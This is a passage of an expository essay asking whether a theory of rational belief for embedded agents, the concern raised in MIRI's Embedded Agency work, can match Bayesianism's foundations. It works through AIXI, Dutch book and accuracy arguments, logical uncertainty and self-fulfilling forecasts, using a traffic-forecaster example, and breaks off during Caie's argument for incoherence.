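# Can a theory of rational belief for situated agents match the foundations of Bayesianism?

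## Agents outside the world and agents inside it

Bayesianism is a theory of rational belief. Bayesians hold that beliefs come in degrees, that these degrees should obey the laws of probability, and that evidence should change them by one fixed rule. Since the 1920s, philosophers and mathematicians have defended these claims with arguments from betting, accuracy, rational choice and success in learning. In most of these arguments, the reasoner looks at the world from outside it.

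In *Embedded World-Models* (2018), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote that they would like "a theory of rational belief for situated agents" with foundations about as strong as those Bayesianism has for dualistic agents. A situated agent, which they also call an embedded agent, is part of the world it has beliefs about. A dualistic agent is separate from its world and interacts with it only through fixed inputs and outputs.

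Demski and Garrabrant's complaint began with AIXI, an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined mathematically. AIXI defines rational learning and action precisely, but only for an agent far larger than the world it has to learn about. Demski and Garrabrant also considered a proposal by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, who place the agent inside the environment. But Orseau and Ring measure the agent's intelligence from the position of a sort of super-intelligent designer, who surveys reality from outside and selects an agent to put in. Their measure therefore still depends on a view from outside, which nobody in the world has.

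Demski and Garrabrant worry that the concepts theorists use to describe agency do not carry over well to agents inside the world. They take this as a sign that the concepts are wrong, and they think that people who build powerful optimizers with wrong concepts are in a bad position. In MIRI's *Embedded Curiosities* (2018), the last essay of the same series, they warn against reading this general worry as a prediction that some future AI system will fail because it is too Bayesian. They also do not ask for a theory that a computer could run. They compare themselves to a theoretical computer scientist who studies an intractable model to understand something that also turns up in tractable ones. Whether a theory so abstract could be useful to a limited agent is disputed. They object to AIXI because they think its idealization removes what they want to understand, not because it is impractical.

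### Credences and how evidence changes them

A credence is a degree of belief, given as a number from 0 to 1. Suppose that a traffic forecaster wonders in the morning whether a certain bridge will jam in the evening. She also does not know whether the football match nearby has sold out. She has these credences in the four possibilities:

| | Bridge jams | Bridge stays clear |
|---|---|---|
| Match sold out | 0.24 | 0.16 |
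| Match not sold out | 0.06 | 0.54 |

Her credences are coherent, meaning they follow the laws of probability. None is negative, the four add up to 1, and her credence in any broader claim is the sum of her credences in the possibilities where that claim is true. For example, her credence in a jam is 0.24 + 0.06, or 0.30. These credences are her prior because she has them before getting the evidence.

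At noon she learns that the match has sold out. Bayesians tell her to respond by conditioning, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* breaks into simple steps. She drops to zero every possibility that the evidence excludes, here the whole bottom row. Then she rescales the remaining credences by a common factor so that they add up to 1 again. The top row adds up to 0.40, so she divides each entry by 0.40 and gets 0.60 for a jam and 0.40 for a clear bridge. In symbols:

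P(jam | sold out) = P(jam and sold out) / P(sold out) = 0.24 / 0.40 = 0.60

Her credence in a jam has doubled, but the ratio between the two remaining possibilities is still three to two. Much of the rule's intuitive appeal comes from preserving this ratio. The match has sold out in both possibilities, so the news gives her no reason to favour one over the other.

Coherence does not determine which numbers should go in the table. A second forecaster with a different coherent prior could hear the same news and lower his credence in a jam. Bayesians disagree about whether anything beyond coherence restricts a prior.

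Conditioning also only redistributes credence among the possibilities the forecaster started with. Rescaling a credence of zero leaves it at zero, so if she initially gave the truth no credence, no amount of evidence will lead her to it. Theorists who want to prove that Bayesian learning succeeds therefore commonly assume realizability, which means that the prior gives the true world positive probability.

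### The player and the inhabitant

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), which collects the earlier essays, contrasts the two kinds of agent through two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function from button presses to pixels. He can hold in his head every game he might be playing, and he is uncertain only about which one it is. He never needs to think about himself, because his brain is not part of the game. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to influence, without a screen or controller, and her thoughts and actions are also facts about that environment.

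AIXI is the mathematical version of Alexei. It starts from the Solomonoff prior, the probability distribution over the outputs of a universal computer (one that can run any program) fed random bits from coin flips. A particular ten-bit program turns up with probability 1 in 1,024, and a particular twenty-bit program with probability about 1 in a million, so every program has some weight and shorter programs have more. AIXI treats programs as hypotheses about its environment. At each step it keeps the ones that fit its history of actions, observations and rewards, weights them by length, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

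If a computer program generates AIXI's world, realizability holds automatically. Demski and Garrabrant note that even if no program does, a guarantee about prediction still holds. Suppose we score a predictor by the bits of surprise it accumulates as the evidence comes in. A predictor that uses the Solomonoff prior will never fall more than about ten bits behind a given ten-bit program, however long the sequence runs and whether or not that program generates the world. The known results on how well AIXI acts, however, all assume realizability.

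No computer can calculate the Solomonoff prior, so AIXI is not a program and does not appear among its own hypotheses. It can consider every computable world because it is outside them, made of what Demski and Garrabrant call "a more powerful sort of stuff" than its environment.

In a short reference article, also titled *Embedded Agency*, Pace and Noosphere89 extend the charge from AIXI to Bayesianism in general. They claim that Bayesianism implicitly separates the agent from the things it has beliefs about. That seems a little hasty, since nothing in the forecaster's table marks such a boundary, and she could add rows for facts about herself. Theorists introduce the separation when they further assume that her list includes the truth, that she knows what each entry implies, that the facts do not depend on her numbers, and that she knows which of the world's events count as her evidence.

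### What the situated agent lacks

Alexei has all of these advantages, but Emmy gets none of them automatically. Demski and Garrabrant's list of differences covers agency as a whole, so it also includes that Emmy can improve herself and is made of parts. Four shortages matter for belief, and they are more closely connected than a list suggests.

Emmy lacks room for an exact model of her world, because it would have to include an exact model of herself, which alone would be as large as she is. Whether realizability therefore fails depends on what it means to hold a hypothesis. If she must store every detail of the world it describes, it seems that no hypothesis she can hold in full is exactly true, and realizability fails. But a short description can specify a very large world. A program can even contain its own complete source code, by a trick called quining, which Demski and Garrabrant use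 in examples of their own. They also allow that an agent smaller than its world might know the true physics and the initial conditions. Such an agent has the right hypothesis but is limited by inference rather than storage, since it can work out only a little of what the hypothesis implies.

The second shortage is a lack of logical omniscience, which is knowledge of every logical consequence of one's beliefs. Coherence already requires this knowledge. A logical truth holds in every possibility on the list, and the credences in those possibilities add up to 1, so the logical truth must have credence 1, however hard it is to prove. Real reasoners fall far short of this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Einstein, who worked out in 1915 that general relativity entails a peculiarity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for at least fifty years. He rightly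 became more confident in his theory, although he had collected no new data. Conditioning cannot account for this change, because an ideal Bayesian would have seen the entailment as soon as he had the theory.

Einstein's predicament is an example of logical uncertainty, or uncertainty about what follows from what one already accepts. Any agent who conditions on observations can face it, not only mathematicians and theoretical physicists, because conditioning requires knowing how probable each hypothesis makes the observation. An agent who cannot work out what a hypothesis predicts does not know how much credit to give it. Garrabrant and colleagues developed logical induction as an attempt at a theory of good reasoning under this kind of uncertainty. Its standard is that nobody who bets against an agent's credences, using a strategy a computer can carry out reasonably fast, should be able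 to win without limit while risking only a limited sum.

The third shortage is that Emmy's world changes in response to her model of it, however much she can compute. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone drawing a map of an unfinished road while the builders read the map and build so as to prove it wrong. The traffic forecaster can face the same difficulty if she announces her forecasts on the radio. Suppose drivers avoid the bridge whenever she puts the chance of a jam above one half, and otherwise crowd onto it. If she announces 0.60, the bridge stays clear, and if she announces 0.40, it jams. No figure she announces will match what then happens, even if she knows exactly how the drivers respond. Her credences can still be perfectly coherent, but she can no longer assume that the facts stay the same whichever credence she adopts.

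She could keep her forecast to herself, and many beliefs have no noticeable effect on what they are about. But a situated agent's credence is a physical state, which other agents may read, predict or react to, so a general theory cannot assume that it has no effect. Other reasoners also make realizability harder to assume. Its counterpart in game theory is the grain of truth assumption, that each player's prior gives positive probability to what the other players actually do. For a single learner, realizability may be unrealistic, but a theorist can normally assume it without contradiction, whereas the assumption can be inconsistent when each player is trying to outguess the rest.

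Finally, Emmy is not given a boundary between herself and everything else. Alexei's evidence is whatever appears on the screen, but Emmy's eyes, memory and decisions are all parts of the world. If the world also contains an exact copy of her, a complete physical description of it will not tell her which of the two she is. "I see a red light" is a definite claim about that world only once the speaker and the time are specified. MIRI tentatively suggests a bridging hypothesis, which would connect what an agent knows of itself by introspection to a description of the universe, but doubts whether this is the right structure.

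More memory and faster hardware would ease the lack of room and the lack of logical knowledge, which also limit a slow dualistic agent. But better hardware would not stop the drivers from responding to the radio or let Emmy work out which copy she is. For this reason, Demski and Garrabrant argue that embedded agents also face problems that are "different in kind", and they do not regard the task as finding approximations to Bayesian reasoning that need less computation.

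### What makes a foundation strong

The question assumes that Bayesianism has strong foundations. Part of the usual case for this is that many arguments reach the same conclusion. According to *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), a large family of theorems supports the view that an agent that avoids dominated strategies will look from outside as if it had probabilities and consistent preferences. A strategy is dominated if some other available strategy would beat it. The essay *there are no coherence theorems* argues that no such theorems exist, disputing the claim that incoherent agents must follow dominated strategies.

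Agreement means little if the premises are weak. Demski has sorted the axioms of decision theory into three grades according to the justification available for them.

The top grade contains axioms whose violators suffer a loss. His example is transitivity, the rule that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. The 2017 essay illustrates the loss with a diner who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. The diner pays a penny to swap his mushroom slice for pineapple, then swaps for free to onion and back to mushroom. He now has the slice he started with and a penny less.

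Axioms of the middle grade merely seem right. Demski puts the independence axiom in this grade. It says that someone who prefers A to B should also prefer a gamble with A as one of the prizes to the same gamble with B in its place. People who break this rule seem to be making a mistake. Demski suspected that there could be an argument that they lose something by it, but he had not seen one.

The bottom grade is for what he calls structural axioms, which are there to make the proof work. He includes continuity, the axiom that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. He acknowledges that many people would rank continuity higher. People can disagree about where an axiom belongs and still accept the idea behind the grading, that a theorem supports its conclusion only as well as its worst axiom allows.

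These grades, and some complications that philosophers have found in the betting arguments, suggest four tests for any proposed foundation. The tests are original to this report.

1. *Does violation cost something?* This is Demski's top grade turned into a question. The cost has to be one that the violator minds, such as lost money or lost accuracy, and the argument has to say when it falls due. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent, that together lose money however things turn out, but an agent who never places the bets never loses the money.

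2. *Does conformity avoid that cost?* The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* makes the point for betting: the threat of a sure loss is a reason to obey the laws of probability only if obeying them can remove the threat. Kemeny and Lehman each proved in 1955 that it does, for a restricted class of bets. Inside the world there is no general assurance of this kind. If every figure that the forecaster could broadcast will turn out wrong, then being wrong is no objection to any one of them.

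3. *Can the agents addressed conform?* If "ought" implies "can", a norm that no agent in the world is able to follow is a doubtful norm for agents in the world. Full coherence brings logical omniscience with it, and no mechanical procedure can decide for every sentence whether it is a logical truth. Bayesians have a reasonable reply, which is that an ideal can be worth striving for even when it is out of reach. A norm should therefore get partial credit here if agents can come closer to it and gain something by doing so.

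4. *Do independent arguments agree?* Any single argument may hide a bad premise, and several arguments are unlikely to hide the same one if their premises really differ. That condition is easy to overlook. Demski observes that the best-known argument for maximizing expected utility starts with agents who already handle gambles by the laws of probability, while the Dutch book argument for those laws starts with agents who already choose by expected utility. Each takes for granted what the other is supposed to establish, so their agreement counts for less than it appears to.

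The dualistic agent does not pass these tests easily either. It passes the third only because theorists define it as able to do whatever the norms require, and Demski thinks the two arguments just mentioned are not enough to justify Bayesian decision theory as a whole. A theory for situated agents could therefore have gaps and still match the Bayesian foundations. But it cannot pass the third test in the same way, because a situated agent's limits are part of what the theory is about.

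## What betting arguments prove and what they assume

The betting argument for coherence began in the 1920s, when Frank Ramsey mentioned in passing that anyone whose credences break the laws of probability is open to a Dutch book. He said so little about it that, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers have argued a good deal about what he meant to show and whether a sound version of the argument exists.

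The argument needs a link between credences and prices. The philosopher Alan Hájek uses the standard link, which is that a person's credence in a claim is the price, in dollars, at which she would be equally happy to buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true. If her credence in heads is one half, she values a ticket on heads at 50 cents.

### The Dutch book theorem and its converse

Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and also 0.6 that it will not. She will pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains and 60 cents for another that pays $1 if it does not. She spends $1.20 and exactly one ticket pays, so she loses 20 cents whatever the weather. If both credences were 0.4, a bookmaker would buy the two tickets from her instead, and she would take in 80 cents and owe $1.

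Jonathan Weisberg, in *Varieties of Bayesianism*, states the general result. Let w be a possible world, and let w(A) be 1 if A is true in w and 0 if it is false. A bet on A with stake S pays S·w(A), and an agent with credence p(A) regards S·p(A) as its fair price. A set of bets on the claims A₁, A₂ and so on, each at its fair price, then brings her

net(w) = Σ Sⱼ·w(Aⱼ) − Σ Sⱼ·p(Aⱼ)

A negative stake means she sells the ticket instead of buying it. The bets are a Dutch book if net(w) is below zero in every possible world w. According to the Dutch book theorem, some finite set of bets is a Dutch book against her whenever p breaks the laws of probability.

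Kemeny and Lehman proved the converse theorem, that if p obeys those laws, no finite Dutch book exists. By the agent's own credences, each fair bet has an expected gain of zero, so the whole set does too. That expected gain is an average of net(w) across the possible worlds, so net(w) cannot be negative in all of them. Coherence does not prevent ordinary losses, and a coherent agent with foolish credences can still lose every bet she makes.

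### Bets against agents who do not condition

Both theorems concern credences at a single time. David Lewis devised the bets that extend the argument to conditioning, and Paul Teller reported them in 1973. The traffic forecaster can serve as the victim. Her credence that the match has sold out is 0.40, and her credence in a jam, given that it has, is 0.60. Suppose she announces that if she learns the match has sold out, she will set her credence in a jam at 0.50. In the morning a bookmaker sells her three tickets at prices she considers fair:

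| The ticket pays if | Payout | Price |
|---|---|---|
| the match has sold out and the bridge jams | $1.00 | 24 cents |
| the match has not sold out | 60 cents | 36 cents |
| the match has sold out | 10 cents | 4 cents |

She pays 64 cents in all. If the match has not sold out, she collects 60 cents and loses 4 cents. If it has, she collects 10 cents, and the bookmaker then buys from her a $1 ticket on a jam at her new price of 50 cents, so she again receives 60 cents and loses 4. Whether there is a jam does not change her total, because if there is one she collects $1 on her first ticket and pays out $1 on the one she sold.

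The first two tickets together make a bet on a jam at 60 cents, with a refund if the match has not sold out. She is buying at 60 cents and selling at 50, and the small third ticket spreads the loss so that she loses money whether or not the match has sold out. If she had announced a figure above 0.60, the bookmaker would have traded in the other direction. Talbott's (2008) *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology* works through an example of that kind, in which the agent sells a bet for 50 cents, buys it back for 60, and loses 2 cents in every case.

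Brian Skyrms proved the converse in 1987, showing that no bookmaker can guarantee a loss for an agent who conditions. Any bet she would accept after the news is one she could have accepted beforehand, with the bet called off if the news does not come. The whole series is therefore equivalent to a set of bets at her original credences, which are coherent.

The bookmaker needed her announcement because he fixed the payout on the third ticket by subtracting 0.50 from 0.60. If the match had sold out and she had moved to 0.70 instead, the same tickets would have earned her 16 cents. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) therefore concludes that an agent ought to plan to update by conditioning. The argument does not apply to an agent who has no plan.

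The theorems also assume that she knows beforehand what she might learn, and that she will learn exactly one of those possibilities. J. Dmitri Gallow (2019), in *Diachronic Dutch Books and Evidential Import*, stresses that assumptions about which evidence might arrive are not trivial, and an agent who is unsure what day it is may be unable to satisfy them.

The argument may also prove too much. Similar bets support a principle called Reflection, according to which my credence in a claim, on the supposition that I will later have credence x in it, should be x. But a man who expects to be drunk tonight, and sure that he can drive home safely, should not share that confidence now. Weisberg informally estimates that almost all Bayesians reject Reflection. Some take its Dutch book as a sign that something is wrong with the method, but Bas van Fraassen, who first drew attention to it, concluded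 that rationality requires Reflection. The two cases differ in that conditioning protects an agent from such betting strategies, whereas an agent who obeys Reflection can still fall victim to them by failing to condition.

### Is a sure loss a fault in belief?

Betting prices are an imperfect measure of belief. If losing 50 cents would hurt someone more than winning 50 cents would please her, she will refuse an even bet on a fair coin, even though her credence in heads is one half. Weisberg replies that money can stand in for whatever she does value.

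She can also decline to bet at all. Defenders usually answer that the bets expose a flaw whether or not she takes them, since a deal that is certain to lose counts as fair by her credences. David Christensen (1996), in *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized*, compares a person who is more confident of P than of "P or Q" with one who believes P and disbelieves "P or Q". Both depart from ideal rationality in much the same way. This plausibly explains what is wrong with incoherence, but it gives up some of the argument's original appeal. Someone who dislikes losing money has an obvious reason to avoid a Dutch book, but may still ask why this kind of consistency matters.

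A more technical objection concerns the step from single bets to sets of bets. Suppose A and B cannot both be true, and someone has credence 0.4 in each but 0.7 in "A or B". She pays 40 cents for a ticket on A and 40 cents for a ticket on B, sells a ticket on "A or B" for 70 cents, and is sure to lose 10 cents. The argument assumes that if she finds each deal fair, she must also find the three together fair. Frederic Schick challenged this package principle in 1986. Weisberg thinks that valuing the first two tickets at 80 cents together comes very close to assuming that credences in A and B add up, which is the law in dispute.

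Defenders can point out that, to avoid the loss, she would have to drop her price for a ticket on B to 30 cents once she holds a ticket on A. She can do this, but then she has no single price for B, and it is unclear what her credence of 0.4 amounts to. The package principle therefore looks reasonable for a few small bets that she makes together.

The principle that bets acceptable one by one are also acceptable together looks weaker when the bets are spread over time. Christensen argued in 1991 that no single state of belief regards all of Lewis's bets as fair, since the forecaster judges some by her morning credences and the last by her later ones. For infinitely many bets, the principle can fail. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne imagine that God has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces and will expel Eve from Eden if she eats infinitely many. Whichever other pieces she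 takes, each further piece is worth having, but she should not take them all. This example matters for situated agents because some of the bets proposed for them continue without end.

### The bookmaker who has computed the digit

The phrase "in every possible world" introduces the outside standpoint. The theorem's possible worlds are the logically possible ones, which exclude every world that contains a contradiction, however deeply hidden. A situated agent has not ruled out all of those contradictory worlds and never will.

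Suppose the forecaster has to price ten $1 tickets on a remote digit of pi, one for each value from 0 to 9. She has no idea what the digit is, so she prices every ticket at 10 cents. Her prices add up to $1 and seem sensible. But the bookmaker has computed the digit, which is 7. He buys the ticket on 7 from her for 10 cents and collects $1. The digit is 7 in every possible world, so her loss of 90 cents is a sure loss, and the bet counts as a Dutch book.

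A bookmaker who has watched a horse race can win every bet he takes from people who have not, but nobody thinks this shows that his customers are irrational. They lose because he knows something they do not, and the forecaster loses for the same reason. The theorem treats the two cases differently only because the race could have gone otherwise and the digit could not. That difference matters to a being who can see at once what is possible, but to the forecaster the race result and the digit are both facts she has not found out.

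Her only sure defence is to compute the digit. Ian Hacking's *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (1967) discusses the statistician Leonard Savage's admission that full compliance with the theory would require the computation even when it costs more than the bet could win. The theory gives her no way to take that cost into account.

The definition of a Dutch book also holds the facts fixed while her credences vary. If she broadcasts her forecasts and drivers respond perversely, as in the earlier example, a bookmaker who understands the drivers can sell her jam tickets whenever she announces a figure above one half and buy them from her otherwise. He wins every time, as long as she trades at the announced price. The converse theorem remains true, because it is still logically possible that she announces 0.60 and the bridge jams. But the theorem does not protect her, since she loses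 in every world that the drivers' habits allow.

### Possibility relative to what the agent knows

Hacking responded by replacing logical possibility with possibility relative to what the agent knows. On his view, she must give credence 1 to a logical truth only if she knows it is a logical truth, and her credences must add up across claims she knows to be incompatible. A set of bets shows that she is at fault only if she loses in every world she cannot rule out. For all she knows, the digit of pi could be 3, and in that world she keeps the bookmaker's 10 cents, so her prices are no longer at fault. The person with credence 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain is still at fault, because she knows that exactly one will happen.

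Hacking's proposal makes the norm easier to meet, but the less logic an agent knows, the harder it is to show that she is irrational. If she has not noticed that a whole number greater than 1 is either prime or has a smaller factor above 1, the proposal allows her to price both claims about a given number at 60 cents. Much also depends on what counts as knowing. If she knows P, and knows that P implies Q, but has never put the two together, the proposal needs a further rule to determine whether she may doubt Q.

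The revised argument also gives no guidance about the digits themselves. It permits a price of 10 cents on each of the ten digits, but it also permits 91 cents on the digit 4 and one cent on each of the others. Most people would think that someone with no relevant information should prefer the equal prices. The argument doesn't explain why, or how her credences should change as she begins to calculate. Full Bayesian coherence also leaves priors open, but it at least settles what an agent should think about mathematics.

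### Degrees of incoherence

Another response keeps full coherence as the ideal and measures how far an agent falls short of it. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane proposed measuring incoherence by the largest sure loss that a bookmaker can inflict, relative to the size of the bets. The loss has to be scaled because doubling the stakes doubles it. One of their methods divides the sure loss by a total found by adding up the most the agent could lose on each bet.

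The person with credences of 0.6 and 0.6 loses 20 cents on tickets that cost her $1.20, a score of one sixth. In a milder example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an agent with credences of 0.51 in a claim and 0.51 in its negation loses 2 cents on tickets that cost $1.02, a score of about 2%. By this measure, the first person can gain by coming closer to coherence even if she never reaches it.

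The philosopher Julia Staffel asks which measure best captures the overall incoherence of a person's beliefs. A score based only on the worst loss may hardly distinguish someone with one bad pair of credences from someone with fifty such pairs. She prefers measures that register every fault, and these include measures of distance from the nearest coherent credences.

But the scores still depend on the list of possible worlds. The most that the forecaster could lose by selling her ticket on the digit 7 is 90 cents, and she is sure to lose all of it, so her score is 100%. That makes her six times as incoherent as the person who thinks that rain and no rain are both likely. Dividing by the payouts on the tickets does not help, because the scores then become 90% for her and 10% for the other person. A sensible ranking would have to count only the worlds that she cannot rule out, as Hacking suggested,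 and would share the drawbacks of his proposal.

Agents may also be unable to tell how they score. A comment on the essay *Dutch Books and Decision Theory* shows that a Dutch book can be hard to recognize. Take n claims, each of which joins three simple statements or their denials with "and". Someone sells a ticket on each claim for $1 and promises to pay $(n + 1) if the claim is true. The seller takes in $n, so she is sure to lose exactly when at least one of the claims has to be true. A fast general method for detecting Dutch books would therefore quickly solve a logical problem for which computer scientists know no fast method.

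### Changing one's mind without a rule

Lewis's betting argument applies to agents who become certain of their evidence. Richard Jeffrey thought that learning rarely works this way. In *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning*, Richard Bradley (2005) describes Jeffrey's radical probabilism as the view that learning has no ideal, unbiased starting point and that a change of belief can be justified even when the agent learns nothing for certain.

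Suppose that the forecaster hears a crackling radio report that seems to say the match has sold out, and her credence that it has rises to 0.80. Conditioning does not apply, since no statement about the match has become certain. Jeffrey's rule takes a weighted average of what she would believe in either case. Her credence in a jam is 0.60 given that the match has sold out and 0.10 given that it has not, so

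P_new(jam) = (0.80 × 0.60) + (0.20 × 0.10) = 0.50

The rule requires rigidity, meaning that the two conditional credences stay the same while her credence about the match changes. Skyrms also proved Dutch book theorems for this rule that closely resemble those for conditioning. But Jeffrey did not think rigidity always holds, and neither does Bradley. Bradley regards conditioning and Jeffrey's rule as tools of judgment, not valid rules of inference. Simon Huttegger (2017) works in the same tradition and extends the Bayesian idea of consistent learning to agents with much more limited information than Bayesians usually assume.

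In 2020 Demski used Jeffrey's view to explain what he had learned from logical induction. He accepts the betting argument for coherence at a single time, or for something close to it. He objects to the argument for conditioning, which assumes that both the agent and the bookmaker know how she will respond to the evidence. If she does know, Demski agrees that her response should be rigid. If neither of them can foresee it, the bookmaker cannot choose bets that guarantee her a loss, so the argument rules out almost no single change of credence. The main exception is raising a credence from zero.

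Demski uses logical uncertainty to answer the Bayesian objection that every mechanism follows some rule, so its changes of mind must be predictable. An agent may follow a fixed rule and still be unable to say what the rule will produce until she has finished the calculation. This seems to me the best reason for a situated agent to take radical probabilism seriously, though Jeffrey's own reasons were different. He doubted that anyone can find a point in the nervous system where a signal stops being external and becomes an observation held with certainty. Demski likes the idea of doing without such a boundary but has not found an explanation in Jeffrey of how to do it.

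Some constraints still apply when nobody can foresee the changes. Suppose the forecaster's credence in a jam is 0.30, but she expects it, on average, to be 0.25 by the evening. A bookmaker pays her 25 cents for a note that will pay him her evening credence in dollars. He also sells her, for 30 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if there is a jam. In the evening he collects on the note and uses exactly that sum to buy back the ticket. She loses 5 cents whatever her evening credence is. To avoid this sure loss, her present credence must equal her expected future credence. Demski adds, with some caution about the exact conditions, that if she is going to learn whether E is true, her credences after learning it must on average match what conditioning would have given her.

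Her credence in each claim must also converge. If her credence in some claim keeps falling below 0.4 and rising above 0.6 for ever, a bookmaker can buy tickets from her at 40 cents and sell them back at 60 as often as he likes. A similar argument supports calibration. If events to which she gives 80% happen 90% of the time, a bookmaker who keeps buying tickets from her at 85 cents will profit in the long run.

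Demski would also like her to trust her own future judgment, roughly as Reflection requires, but only when she respects the reasoning that produced it. She need not defer to what she would believe after taking a drug that scrambled her opinions. This restriction handles the drunk driver case sensibly, but Demski acknowledges that it is his interpretation of the axioms and does not follow from them.

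### Which bookmakers count

The arguments for settling down and for calibration use bookmakers who take risks. A bookmaker who buys a ticket at 40 cents, expecting the price to rise again, is left holding it if the price never does. He has no guaranteed profit on any given purchase, so his bets are not a Dutch book in the ordinary sense. Demski justifies these bets by the standard of logical induction, which is whether a bookmaker can make unlimited profit with a strategy that a computer can carry out in polynomial time. For bookmakers who must be certain of a gain, he refers to a separate proof of convergence that Sandy Zabell describes.

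Traditionally, the bookmaker knows the agent's present credences but not her future credences or the outcome of the bets. Demski thinks this condition stops making sense under logical uncertainty, because the outcome and her future credences may both be computable from facts already available. A bookmaker with only a pencil may know as little about a digit of pi as the forecaster does, but with a fast computer and the same public information, he can take 90 cents from her.

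One critic of Demski's account argued that if every computable bookmaker counts, a much larger bookmaker can find out how an agent who does not condition works and exploit her. Demski agrees that someone who can foresee her changes of mind may be able to take her money. He does not think this makes her irrational, because a Dutch book is supposed to be something an ignorant bookmaker can achieve.

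His reply is reasonable, but it changes what the argument can claim. Losing a bet to a better-informed bookmaker costs the forecaster just as much money, so the argument can exclude him only on the grounds that no agent of her size could have avoided the loss. This issue doesn't arise for a logically omniscient agent, because no amount of calculation would give a bookmaker an advantage over her. For the forecaster, the standard depends on how much the bookmaker can calculate, so her 10-cent price on the digit 7 is acceptable against a bookmaker with a pencil but a mistake against one with a computer.

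## Accuracy arguments when a belief changes the facts

Defenders of betting arguments judge credences by how much money someone would lose by betting on them. Newer arguments use accuracy instead, meaning how close the credences are to the truth. Accuracy should matter even to someone who never bets, so defenders of these arguments do not have to explain why losing money shows a fault in someone's beliefs.

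The most common measure of closeness is the Brier score. Give each claim a truth value of 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. The penalty for a credence is the square of its distance from the truth value, and the penalties for several claims add up:

penalty = Σ (credence in Aᵢ − truth value of Aᵢ)²

A penalty of zero is perfect accuracy.

### The accuracy dominance theorem

The person in the earlier example has credence 0.6 that it will rain and 0.6 that it will not. If it rains, her penalty is (0.6 − 1)² + (0.6 − 0)², or 0.52. If it stays dry, the two terms swap and her penalty is still 0.52. With credence 0.5 in each claim, her penalty would be 0.50 in either case. The coherent pair dominates hers, meaning that it is more accurate whether or not it rains.

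A diagram helps explain why such a pair always exists. Plot her credence in rain along one axis and her credence in no rain along the other. Rain is the point (1, 0), a dry day is (0, 1), and the coherent pairs fill the straight line between them. Her own point lies off this line, and the perpendicular from it meets the line at (0.5, 0.5). By Pythagoras's theorem, her squared distance from either end of the line is the squared distance from that end to (0.5, 0.5), which is 0.50, plus the squared length of the perpendicular, which is 0.02. Moving to (0.5, 0.5) therefore reduces her squared distance by 0.02 in both worlds. With more claims, the coherent credences fill a solid with possible worlds at its corners, and moving from a point outside the solid to the nearest point in it again brings her closer to every corner.

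Bruno de Finetti proved the general theorem for the Brier score. For every incoherent set of credences in finitely many claims, some coherent set is more accurate in every possible world. No coherent set is less accurate than another set in every possible world. In 1998 James Joyce turned this kind of mathematics into an argument about rational belief. Joel Predd and colleagues extended the theorem in 2009 to a large class of strictly proper scores. Under a strictly proper score, such as the Brier score, a person expects to do best by reporting her actual credence. Someone with credence 0.3 in rain, for example, expects a Brier penalty of 0.21 if she reports 0.3 and 0.25 if she reports 0.5.

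The argument needs two premises to get from the theorem to a norm. The first is that accuracy is the only fundamental source of epistemic value for a credence (Richard Pettigrew, *Accuracy and the credence-belief connection*). The second, from decision theory, is that nobody should choose an option if another is better in every possible state of the world (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms*, 2011).

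If an agent has finitely many credences, coherence ensures that no rival set of credences is more accurate in every world. But according to *On Accuracy and Coherence with Infinite Opinion Sets* (2020), a coherent agent with infinitely many credences can still be less accurate in total than some rival set in every world. Incoherence does not avoid the problem, because every incoherent set also has such a rival.

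The phrase "every possible world" causes the same difficulty here as it did for betting. The forecaster's credences of 0.1 in each value of the digit of pi have a penalty of 0.90. Certainty that the digit is 7 dominates them, because its penalty is zero in every logically possible world. Hacking's proposal would excuse her here too, with the same drawbacks.

### Facts that depend on the forecast

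The rule from decision theory compares options state by state, which makes sense only if the choice doesn't influence the state. Suppose a student reasons that studying is a waste of time if she is going to pass, and also if she is going to fail. She has misapplied the rule, because studying affects whether she passes. In the accuracy argument, the options are sets of credences, so the argument assumes that the facts don't depend on the credences.

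John McCarthy stated this premise explicitly in 1956, in early work on rewarding forecasters. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) quotes his assumption that "neither the forecaster nor the [principal] can influence the predicted event", where the principal is the person who wants the forecast. Most later work on scoring rules makes the same assumption.

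The accuracy argument fails for Demski and Garrabrant's road map, because the builders read the map in order to prove it wrong. In this case, as MIRI puts it, "different maps create different worlds". Whatever map the cartographer draws, some route would make it perfectly accurate, but the builders will not build that route.

Printing probabilities would not make the mapmaker accurate, just as it did not make the traffic forecaster accurate. Suppose the builders take the road east if her map gives east a probability below 0.5, and west otherwise. Whatever probability she prints for east will then be off by at least 0.5, where 1 means the road goes east and 0 means it goes west.

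### Caie's argument for incoherence

Michael Caie's *Rational Probabilistic Incoherence* (2013) uses cases like this one to argue against coherence itself. Let P be a claim that is true exactly when the agent's credence in P is below 0.5. If the cartographer believes what she prints, "the road will go east" is such a claim. Campbell-Moore's *Self-Referential Probability* (2016) adapts another example, from Hilary Greaves, in which Alice's insecure boss will promote her if and only if her credence that she will be promoted is below 0.5. Alice cannot act well enough to fake a lack of confidence.

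Caie holds that an agent should care about how accurate a set of credences would be if she had them. Suppose she has credence x in P and y in not-P.

- If x is 0.5 or more, P is false and her penalty is x² + (1 − y)². The smallest possible value is 0.25, which she gets with x = 0.5 and y = 1.
- If x is below 0.5, P is true and her penalty is (1 − x)² + y². This is always above 0.25, because 1 − x is greater than 0.5.

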